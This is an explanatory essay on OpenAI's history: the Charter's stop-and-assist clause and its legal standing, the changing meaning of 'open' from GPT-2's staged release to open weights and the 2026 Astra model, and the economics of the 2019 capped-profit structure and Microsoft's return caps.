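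In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) did not repeat the Charter's promise to step aside, but wrote that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Such collaboration could lead to a pause, which the Charter does not mention. However, Altman specified no condition that would trigger one, and OpenAI would not have to give up its own attempt to build AGI.

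OpenAI still had the full Charter on its website in August 2026, including the clause about stepping aside. Euronews (2026) therefore went too far when it compared the Charter with the newer five principles and reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI now seems to prefer the five principles. It introduced its public policy agenda in June 2026 by saying that they guide its work (OpenAI, 2026).

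Altman also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". Yet his post does not mention the Charter or explain which document applies if the two conflict. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to the clause and to describe what it had done to prepare for using it. Both requests are reasonable eight years after OpenAI promised to work out the specifics.

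Altman's stated views have also moved away from the idea behind the clause. According to Euronews, he wrote on his blog in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution is for nobody to have the ring. In November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". If several competing AGI projects are a safeguard, helping one of them win looks like a mistake. This position is respectable and resembles Altman's answer to the Dr. Evil question in 2015, but it is hard to reconcile with the Charter.

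### Staying at the frontier without racing

Critics see a conflict between the Charter's aim of avoiding a race and its commitment to technical leadership. They argue that a laboratory at the cutting edge pushes its rivals to move faster, whatever its intentions. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project and start assisting it does little about this, because it would apply only once that project was close to building AGI. Until then, the Charter commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge.

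Outsiders noticed early on a gap between the Charter and how OpenAI operated. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) reported that the Charter had taken on a "quasi-religious quality". It drew on reporting by Karen Hao, a journalist who had spent three days at OpenAI's office and found that the organisation's public statements did not match how it worked in private.

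Twelve former employees reached a harsher conclusion. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that they wanted to submit a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that OpenAI had used the Charter as a "smokescreen" to attract and keep idealistic staff. The brief's main argument about the clause, which The Decoder quoted, was that if shareholders controlled the business, they would want it to "race ahead to catch up" with a leading rival, perhaps by cutting corners on safety, just when the Charter called for it to stop.

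The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions before her, not because she found its argument wrong. The brief argued against ending the nonprofit's control, a plan OpenAI dropped the following month. But its point about incentives does not depend entirely on formal control, since employees with shares would also lose money if OpenAI stepped aside.

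OpenAI originally replied in the Charter that an organisation that only gives advice cannot do much about AGI's effects, so it has to build advanced systems to have any influence. This argument has some merit. Christiano and his colleagues could test human feedback only because they had programs to train, and governments are more likely to listen to a company with a leading model.

But eight years of technical leadership have not prevented the race that OpenAI feared. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, found that AI executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that month that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. This suggests that being at the frontier gave OpenAI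 less influence over the pace than the Charter assumed. It does not prove that OpenAI should have stayed out of the race, because Google and others would probably have kept going without it.

OpenAI's leaders now argue for limits on everyone. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supports safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but says that pacing AI does not mean stopping innovation. Common limits would deal with the problem of many competitors better than the clause does, but they are much harder to obtain. Rivals and probably governments would have to agree to them, while the clause needs an agreement with only one other laboratory. Curi and colleagues reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has already ruled out a pause because he thinks China would not join it.

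By September 2026, it could be argued that some of the clause's conditions had been met. OpenAI's own leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, and Anthropic was the obvious candidate for a safety-conscious rival. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, said of it and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thought the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. OpenAI could therefore argue that no rival qualified, or that OpenAI itself was ahead. Because the Charter leaves both judgements to OpenAI, outsiders would find it very hard to show that they were wrong.

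### Legal force

The Charter was only a web page in 2018, but OpenAI soon cited its principles in a contract. OpenAI formed a capped-profit company in 2019, and the operating agreement stated that the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could enforce this duty because they supervised the nonprofit, which fully controlled the company. No court ruled on that theory. The agreement did not rank the principles against each other, so directors could have cited technical leadership as a reason not to step aside.

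When OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, Delaware obtained a stronger commitment about the Charter than California did. OpenAI agreed with the Delaware Department of Justice to use the Charter's principles, while its agreement with the California Attorney General explicitly requires it only to publish them. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

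According to the same statement, the promise to stop and assist is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation. Page Hedley, who signed the statement, worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, so he knows the Charter's history, though he is campaigning for a strict reading of it. An attorney general could still go to court over a broken agreement, and San Francisco's Superior Court would hear any dispute under California's agreement.

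California's agreement also does little to stop OpenAI from rewriting the Charter. It lists the changes that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general and those that need the nonprofit's written approval, and neither list includes changes to the Charter. One list mentions the company's "Delaware charter", but that means its certificate of incorporation. If OpenAI deleted the clause, the attorney general would have to argue that the agreement covered the Charter's text as it stood in October 2025.

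Another term, which might help the clause more, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This answers much of the former employees' objection if helping a rival to avoid a dangerous race counts as a safety issue. If it counts as a business decision, the directors must also weigh what shareholders would lose. Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026 that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security".

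## What "open" meant, from 2016 to the present

In his launch-day interview with Steven Levy, Altman said that OpenAI's AI would be "open source and useable by everyone" and that "any of the work that we do will be available to everyone". In the launch post, the founders only encouraged publication and offered to share any patents. Altman had not assumed in his private plans that year that everything would be public.

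People have since judged OpenAI against at least three meanings of "open". Open science means publishing methods and results in enough detail for others to check them. Open source means giving away the software, including an AI model's weights. Shared benefits means people gain from AI whether or not they can see how it works. Altman's remarks to Levy covered all three, but three weeks later Sutskever told his co-founders that only shared benefits were essential.

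### The argument behind Sutskever's email

Sutskever was answering Scott Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*, published on the blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015. Alexander thought Levy's question about a Dr. Evil missed the main danger because it assumed that somebody could control the AI. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. Testing takes years, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Alexander had hoped that the best researchers would understand the danger and work for Dr. Good, giving Dr. Good enough of a lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download it, skip the tests and switch on the AI.

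This argument is strongest if AI improves very suddenly, which Alexander called a hard takeoff, and if powerful AI is hard to control. He accepted that openness would make sense if progress were slow and control easy, because many people would then have AIs of similar strength and nobody could use a monopoly to dominate the rest. Even then, he thought the founders exaggerated the benefit, since governments can break up monopolies. A company with a powerful enough AI might overwhelm a government before it could react, but Alexander answered that nobody should publish an AI that powerful.

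Others were more worried about secrecy. Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, wanted overwhelming public opinion against secret, large-scale AI projects. He expected the first human-level AI to need large computing resources. If he was right, Dr. Amoral would need those resources as well as a download. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, thought people were justifiably afraid of concentrating the power to create AGI, and asked which aspects of research should be open and which closed. This question is more useful than whether AI should be open, because a laboratory can publish its safety methods and keep its weights private.

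Another objection to openness did not depend on a hard takeoff. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that by sharing its results, OpenAI made it easier to create close competitors to DeepMind, some of which might care less about safety.

In his email of 2 January 2016, Sutskever conceded the point about a hard takeoff, but he had in mind someone unscrupulous with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". In 2016 it was mainly large companies and governments that had so much hardware, and they were also the groups most able to monopolise AI. "The Open in openAI means that everyone should benefit", he wrote, so it was "totally OK to not share the science" later on, though sharing it helped recruitment at the time.

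Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later. His reply makes it hard for him to argue that his co-founders had promised him permanent open science. But a one-word reply on a Saturday morning is weak evidence that he had thought it through, and Sutskever had not mentioned selling access to the technology.

On 21 March Brockman asked Musk to check answers he had prepared for a fact-checker at Wired. Brockman wrote that giving away research was best in the short term, but that later "it might be better not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would in all cases be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research", and that those benefits should go to the world rather than to any one institution. Musk replied, "Sounds good." In Wired's article, published in April, Brockman said OpenAI would have a lot of work it was not ready to release, and Sutskever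 did not rule out patenting some of it later.

So an attentive reader could have known four months after the launch that OpenAI might stop sharing. OpenAI had disclosed that safety concerns might lead it to share less, but not that its chief scientist saw openness partly as a way to recruit. Researchers who took a pay cut to work in the open would probably have wanted to know that. That September, OpenAI told the IRS that regular sharing was "central to the mission", but did not mention that its leaders expected to share less.

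### Early tools, papers and code

OpenAI gave away a good deal in its first three years. In April 2016 it released Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the safety team's backflipping robot. Gym contained games and simulated machines that all worked the same way. A program sent an action, and Gym returned what the program would see next and the reward it had earned. Researchers could therefore test different methods on the same tasks and compare the scores.

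Universe followed in December with more than 1,000 games, websites and other applications. Programs used them much as a person does, through the pixels on a screen and a virtual keyboard and mouse. OpenAI also published code for standard learning methods, and in June 2018 it released a paper, code and weights for GPT, its first large language model. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text and can write by doing so repeatedly.

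This was less unusual than OpenAI's name suggested. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already presenting their latest work at conferences, posting it online and sometimes releasing code. Gym and Universe were also fairly easy to give away, because they helped people measure AI and could not do much by themselves.

Some outsiders thought that releasing code would not be enough. In *OpenAI won't benefit humanity without data-sharing*, Lawrence welcomed the launch but called open algorithms only a first step. He thought people were wrong to imagine researchers directly programming an intelligence, because modern systems learn from data. A group that publishes its algorithm but keeps its data private therefore holds back much of what others need, as OpenAI did with its next language model.

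### Withholding GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had more than ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) as GPT. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages. On familiar topics, it could write a page or more of coherent text about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said that OpenAI would not release the full model, the training code or the dataset. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and a technical paper.

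OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It cited the Charter's prediction that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. It also admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today" and that some researchers could already reproduce the model. OpenAI argued that withholding the model would limit who reproduced it at first and give people time to discuss what to do about such systems.

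OpenAI then published larger versions over nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

(OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

In November OpenAI called this its "original staged release plan", which was not quite accurate. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months and had not mentioned releasing larger versions. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its stance in May, when it adopted the staged release. The change was sensible because each version would now produce evidence about the next.

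### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

The outside researchers found that GPT-2 was persuasive. In a Cornell study that OpenAI described in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the model would have done worse unaided. In a later Cornell study, people rated the text's credibility out of 10, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The 774-million version was already public, so releasing the full model would give propagandists little more, and OpenAI gave this as a reason to release it.

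To test deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist writing. The model then produced propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could use it for propaganda, but not that any had done so.

Detection was another problem. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a useful one might need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector with the same 95% catch rate also wrongly flags 5% of human writing. It would flag 95 machine-written articles and 495 human-written ones, so more than four out of five flags would be wrong. With 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten human-written articles.

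After nine months, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for misuse and no actual cases. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. But the half-size version had been public since August and was almost as convincing as the full one, so the lack of observed misuse was reasonable evidence that the full model would not cause an immediate flood of fake text.

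### Attempts to reproduce it

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, chose not to release a large conversational model based on GPT-2. The makers of Grover, a similar news-writing system from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, at first held back its larger versions. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had trained his own copy and would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others.

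Others were not persuaded. Two days after the August release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. By November several groups had released larger language models, so withholding GPT-2 no longer did much to keep the technology from anyone. OpenAI said it had continued with the staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case.

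### Caution or publicity?

Newspapers reported that OpenAI had built an AI too dangerous to release, a stronger claim than the company had made. Many researchers were annoyed. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping its work, spreading fear and preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. Her complaint about reproduction was fair, because OpenAI was announcing record scores from a model that nobody outside the company could examine. It had also given reporters a demonstration before most researchers could test anything.

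But OpenAI's concern was probably sincere, even though the company also got a lot of attention from it. A publicity stunt would not have needed nine months of work with four research institutions, or an admission that the decision might be wrong. OpenAI also published the weights in the end, which makes the publicity explanation even harder to believe.

The fairest criticism of the delay is that OpenAI could not show it had prevented any harm, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. OpenAI did use the time for tests, but nine months is a short time for a society to adapt.

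OpenAI also chose who would study the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* pointed out that outside auditors might fear losing early access if they published unflattering results, and proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who got access. Staged release also fails if anyone leaks the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its makers at first offered it only on their own computers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

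### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a detailed paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2's weights in stages, but it did not release GPT-3's. In June it began offering access through an API, which lets customers' software send text to a model on OpenAI's computers and receive a response.

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering the model through an API. Selling access would help pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such a large model, and OpenAI could respond to misuse. Being able to cut off an abusive customer was a real improvement on staged release. However, a company that cared only about revenue would also choose an API, so outsiders could no longer tell how much of the secrecy was about safety.

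In September 2020 Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could keep using the API, but only Microsoft could work with the underlying model. Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed like the opposite of open. The exclusivity is much easier to explain as something Microsoft wanted in return for its investment than as a safety measure. Safety could justify giving a dangerous model to one trusted company, but not agreeing in advance to refuse every other trustworthy one.

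### Secrecy about GPT-4

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test results and a discussion of risks but not the model's size, design, training data, training method or computing power. It gave competition and safety as reasons. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason for the time being and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its research so openly.

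OpenAI had said in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less because of safety concerns, but it had not told people that it would do so mainly to stay ahead of its competitors. Sutskever's admission of error is also a little odd, because he had planned since January 2016 to share less as AI improved.

Altman also saw openness as a way to compete. In an email to the board on 1 October 2022, which became public in *Musk v. Altman* and is quoted by Willison (2026), he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before the start-up Stability or someone else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The plan had a public benefit, since people could have used the model freely. But the founders had argued for openness in 2015 because it would put AI in many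 hands, and Altman was now recommending it partly to limit competition.

OpenAI did not release that model. It still published the weights of some other systems, such as the speech-recognition model Whisper in September 2022, but released no more downloadable language models until 2025.

### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model with open weights, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about opening its models. Two months later he announced that OpenAI planned to release a new open-weight model. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) explained that open-weight models, unlike open-source ones, come without the training data and methods.

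OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Hugging Face's *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025) called them open source, but they were open-weight models in Reuters' sense. The licence let anyone use, change and sell them. Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. This was a more demanding test than any OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept the design, training data and methods of its most advanced models secret. Two days after releasing the open-weight models, OpenAI launched GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

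### Release policy in late 2026

OpenAI now offers its best models only on computers it controls, and shares weights for weaker ones. It no longer decides alone what it may release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 was the first leading American model to go through a government access process before its public release, in July 2026.

OpenAI's next major model, Astra, raised a much more serious risk than fake news. On 7 August, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the model down because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI confirmed those abilities in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI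 required stronger safeguards for the model, and by the end of the month it was selling access through its API.

One of the safeguards is monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing use, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI can monitor a model only while it runs on computers the company controls, so under this approach it could not safely publish Astra's weights. The case for keeping them secret is far stronger than it was for GPT-2.

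However, keeping weights secret may not delay the technology for long. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the top four models on a widely used index in September were closed and the next four were open. It put the average gap at about four months, less than half the time OpenAI took to release GPT-2. A few months could still matter a great deal if companies use that time to fix the flaws that a model like Astra can find.

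OpenAI also supports open weights politically, though it was somewhat late to do so. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported that the letter warned against "premature restrictions". Masnick's *open weights* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not among the first signatories and signed days later, after its absence had become news.

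Meta, a competitor, has taken up OpenAI's original argument. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported in August that Meta had released a small open model while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned against a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence. He wanted advanced AI to be "broadly distributed", much as Musk and Altman had in 2015. But Meta offered its more powerful model only through a service for developers, so in practice its policy was similar to OpenAI's.

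### How open OpenAI has been

OpenAI has done worst on open science. Outsiders could rebuild GPT-2 from its paper, but not GPT-4. The company does publish safety research and risk assessments, which the Charter said would become more important. These are valuable, but outsiders cannot fully check a company's tests of a model without knowing the model's size or training data.

OpenAI's record on open source is mixed. The certificate's promise to open-source technology "when applicable" left room for exceptions, and OpenAI has released useful code and several sets of weights. But nearly six years passed between the releases of the full GPT-2 and gpt-oss, and by the end of 2019 OpenAI had broken Altman's promise that all of its work would be available to everyone. OpenAI isn't unusual in falling short of the strict definition of open source. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and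 found that none included the full recipe for the training data. In 2024, OpenAI pledged to use its patents only defensively, which protects people who take no action against OpenAI but is weaker than sharing the patents with the world.

**Shared benefits.** OpenAI has its best case here, because hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without paying. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. But Brockman had written that OpenAI would give away *all* the benefits of its research, and that they should not go to any one institution. Cheap or free access gives the public a large share of the benefits, but much of the financial gain goes to investors and employees. OpenAI can also change its prices, restrict what people do with its models or withdraw them, while anyone who downloaded GPT-2 can keep using it indefinitely.

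## The capped-profit company of 2019

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced that it had formed OpenAI LP, a company in which investors and employees could make money up to a fixed limit. The nonprofit would control the company and own any profit above the limit. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and said that no existing legal structure let it raise enough capital while still serving its mission. It expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the following years, but donors had given it less than $100 million by the end of 2018.

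### A doubt inside Microsoft

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman took a different commercial plan to Microsoft, for a new venture that would sell AI training hardware and related services. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, passed the plan around. His chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He wrote that he could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that it could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Judge Gonzalez Rogers quoted his email in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

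Scott was guessing about what donors knew, and he was writing about a hardware business rather than the company OpenAI eventually formed. Some of the big donors did know about OpenAI LP before the public did. Holden Karnofsky was on the board because of Open Philanthropy's grant, Reid Hoffman's foundation became one of the first investors, and Altman sent Musk a draft of the terms in August 2018. But Scott also thought the plan conflicted with why people had given, and telling donors about it would not have resolved that conflict. Microsoft still invested, 16 months after Scott wrote.

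### Who controlled the company

A limited partnership has a general partner, which runs the business, and limited partners, who share in the profits but do not manage it. OpenAI used this form to separate money from control:

1. The board governed the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc.
2. The nonprofit owned all of a company called OpenAI GP LLC.
3. OpenAI GP LLC was the general partner and controlled OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff.
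4. Investors and employees were the limited partners of OpenAI LP.

Investors had no vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board, no matter how much they invested. In March 2019 the board had eight members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for OpenAI LP, and the other five were Karnofsky, Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Shivon Zilis.

Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, which on a board of eight meant three at most. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of the limited partners might conflict with the mission, including every decision to pay investors or employees. For example, at least five directors without stakes would be able to vote on whether to shelve a profitable model because it seemed unsafe.

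This was a real safeguard, but OpenAI did not explain who would decide that a vote involved a conflict. Nearly every important decision at an AI company affects its profits, so a strict reading would have barred directors with stakes from most of the board's serious business, while a loose one would have barred them from very little. The rule also covered only financial stakes. An executive without a stake could vote on everything, despite depending on the company for a job. OpenAI also did not say whether the investment by Hoffman's foundation counted as his stake. He could not personally profit from a charity's gains, but he might still have wanted its investment to do well.

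Outsiders could not easily check the rule about stakes either. In OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020, the nonprofit reported that four of its eight directors were independent. The other four were probably the three employees and Zilis, because the IRS's test of independence takes pay into account and the nonprofit paid Zilis $200,000 that year for about ten hours a week. A board could therefore meet the rule with only half its members independent.

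OpenAI also answered "No" on that return when asked whether any of the listed people took part in an equity-based pay arrangement. It had promised employees "startup-like equity" in 2019, and in 2026 Brockman disclosed a stake worth almost $30 billion. The answer may have been innocent, since he may have received the stake later, or OpenAI may have thought the question did not cover such interests. Either way, the return did not show which directors had stakes.

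### What investors were told to expect

OpenAI warned investors and employees that they might get nothing. They signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to the Charter always came first, even if they lost their whole stake, and a large purple box at the top of the paperwork drew their attention to this. OpenAI's later operating agreement advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warned that the company might never make a profit and could reinvest all its cash instead of paying anyone. In a draft announcement he sent Musk, Altman wrote that investors were clear they "should never expect a profit".

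Investors could accept such a warning and still hope to become very rich, but in practice it made it much harder for them to complain if the board put safety ahead of their returns. OpenAI said in its announcement that it was willing, for example, to merge with a "value-aligned organization" to avoid a dangerous race, even if that left investors with no payout. It attributed this to the Charter, although the Charter promises only to stop competing and start assisting, and does not mention a merger.

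OpenAI hoped to keep the structure until it had completed the mission, but it did not promise to do so. It wrote that "we may update our implementation as the world changes", and anyone who later accuses it of breaking a promise by changing its structure has to account for that caveat. OpenAI said it was committed "legally and personally" to the mission itself.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor in advance. For the first round, the limit was 100 times the investment. In *Profit or Purpose*, an episode of the University of Chicago podcast Capitalisn't, the hosts gave the example of an investor who put in $10 million and could receive at most $1 billion. Co-host Luigi Zingales, an economist, called this an "almost infinite return".

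If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $800 million, the investor would keep all of it. Very few start-up investments return 100 times the original stake, so the cap would matter for the first investors only if OpenAI became one of the most successful companies in history.

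OpenAI said openly that it expected, if it succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and employees. On that assumption, even a very high cap would leave most of the value for the public. In the more ordinary case, where a company does very well but does not transform the economy, such a cap would leave the public little or nothing.

Some critics called the cap on returns a ploy to encourage exaggerated expectations of profit, according to *OpenAI Under Fire*, a 2020 article in an AI newsletter. A cap of 100 times the investment does suggest that a return that large is worth considering. But OpenAI also said it expected later investors to accept lower multiples, and Microsoft did so.

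### Microsoft's three investments

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round and that OpenAI would not disclose Microsoft's cap. The figures became public through *Musk v. Altman*. The multiples below are the most Microsoft could receive divided by the amount it invested.

| Date | Investment | Most Microsoft could receive | Multiple |
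|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | 7.1 |

OpenAI kept its word about lower multiples. Four months after announcing the 100-fold cap, it secured $1 billion from Microsoft with returns capped at 20-fold. Microsoft was getting more than a share of the profits, so the lower cap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI had been too generous to the first round.

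Under an agreement signed alongside the 2019 investment, Microsoft would build a supercomputer for OpenAI and be the only supplier of cloud computing to both the nonprofit and the company. It also got an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year. Because the cap applied only to Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits, and not to what Microsoft could charge OpenAI for computing or earn from its own products built on OpenAI's models, $20 billion understates what Microsoft stood to gain.

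Brockman told Fortune that licensing did not conflict with OpenAI's founding philosophy. He said OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology and would refuse if a licence went against the mission. OpenAI had less freedom than this suggests, since the agreement gave Microsoft one model exclusively, though Brockman may have meant that OpenAI could choose which model.

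During the year of exclusivity, OpenAI could not release that model as open source. The nonprofit was a party to this agreement. The words "when applicable" in the open-source clause of its certificate of incorporation probably permitted it to agree to this, but a commercial contract, rather than a judgement about safety, now limited openness.

According to a 2025 court filing by OpenAI, the certificate of incorporation it filed in April 2020 replaced the promise to seek to "open source" technology with a promise to seek to "distribute" it. The new version gave OpenAI's purpose as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A company can distribute technology by selling access to it, as OpenAI began doing with GPT-3 that June. The new wording fitted what OpenAI was doing much better, but donors in the first four years had given under the old wording.

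### A cap that grows by 20% a year

The limit on Microsoft's 2023 investment started at $60 billion and was to rise by 20% a year from January 2025. The table assumes that the first increase came that month. If growth only began to accrue then, each figure after the initial $60 billion applies a year later than shown.

| January | Limit on the $10 billion investment | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $60 billion | 6 |
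| 2025 | $72 billion | 7.2 |
| 2027 | $104 billion | 10.4 |
| 2030 | $179 billion | 17.9 |
| 2035 | $446 billion | 44.6 |
| 2040 | $1,109 billion | 110.9 |

Growing at 20% a year, the limit doubles in just under four years. By 2040 it would exceed the 100-fold cap that OpenAI had offered its earliest investors, who took far more risk. The first increase, $12 billion, is about 90 times the total donors gave the nonprofit.

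A fixed cap allows a lower annual return the longer investors wait. Six times the investment works out at about 20% a year if Microsoft is paid after ten years, but only about 9% a year after twenty, which is close to the long-run return on American shares. With the annual increase, the most Microsoft could receive *t* years after January 2023 is 5 × 1.2^*t* times its investment, for any *t* of two or more. This allows a return of more than 20% a year, however long the wait.

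In 2019 OpenAI said it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI, so its plan required investors to wait. Investors bear the cost of that delay if their cap is fixed, but if the cap grows, much of the cost falls on the nonprofit, because it receives its share only after investors have reached their limits.

OpenAI did not announce the increase. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a post on an online forum, noted that two publications had reported it in 2023 and that OpenAI had not acknowledged it. The post suggested that OpenAI was more accurately described as a company that negotiates caps with its investors than as a "capped-profit company". That seems right, since a reader who knew only the 100-fold figure could not have worked out what any later investor was owed. In practice the increase made little difference, because OpenAI abandoned the caps in 2025.

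### What the nonprofit handed over

In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said that the new company employed most of its staff and would continue the nonprofit's research. It did not say who would own the research already done. An OpenAI representative later testified that the nonprofit had moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property to the for-profit.

"All" may be slightly too strong. The nonprofit still reported 11 employees in 2020, down from 113 in 2018, and at least two of them split their working week equally between it and related companies.

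OpenAI disclosed the transfer, at least in part, on its 2020 tax return, which said that it had "contributed assets" to the partnership. It told the IRS that it had protected its tax exemption by keeping control of the general partner, by putting charitable purposes ahead of profit in the partnership agreement, and by requiring fair terms in its contracts with the partnership. It admitted that it had no written policy on joint ventures. Four years earlier, it had told the IRS that it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies.

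The return did not list the assets or give their value. At the end of 2020, the nonprofit had $21.4 million in assets, all but $987,414 of it in cash, equipment and prepaid expenses, so its interest in OpenAI LP cannot have been recorded at more than $987,414. By then Microsoft had paid $1 billion for a limited share of the company's profits. Accountants often record little or no value for software an organisation develops itself, so the low figure does not show that the nonprofit gave its technology away for too little, but without a list or valuation of the assets, the public had no way to judge the exchange.

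In return, the nonprofit got control and all profits above the caps. Not For Private Gain counts both among the most valuable protections in the old structure, along with the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI the company developed. But the right to the excess profits was worth less than it sounded, because the company had to reach a total profit cap that OpenAI's representative put "north of $250 billion" before the nonprofit shared in the residual returns.

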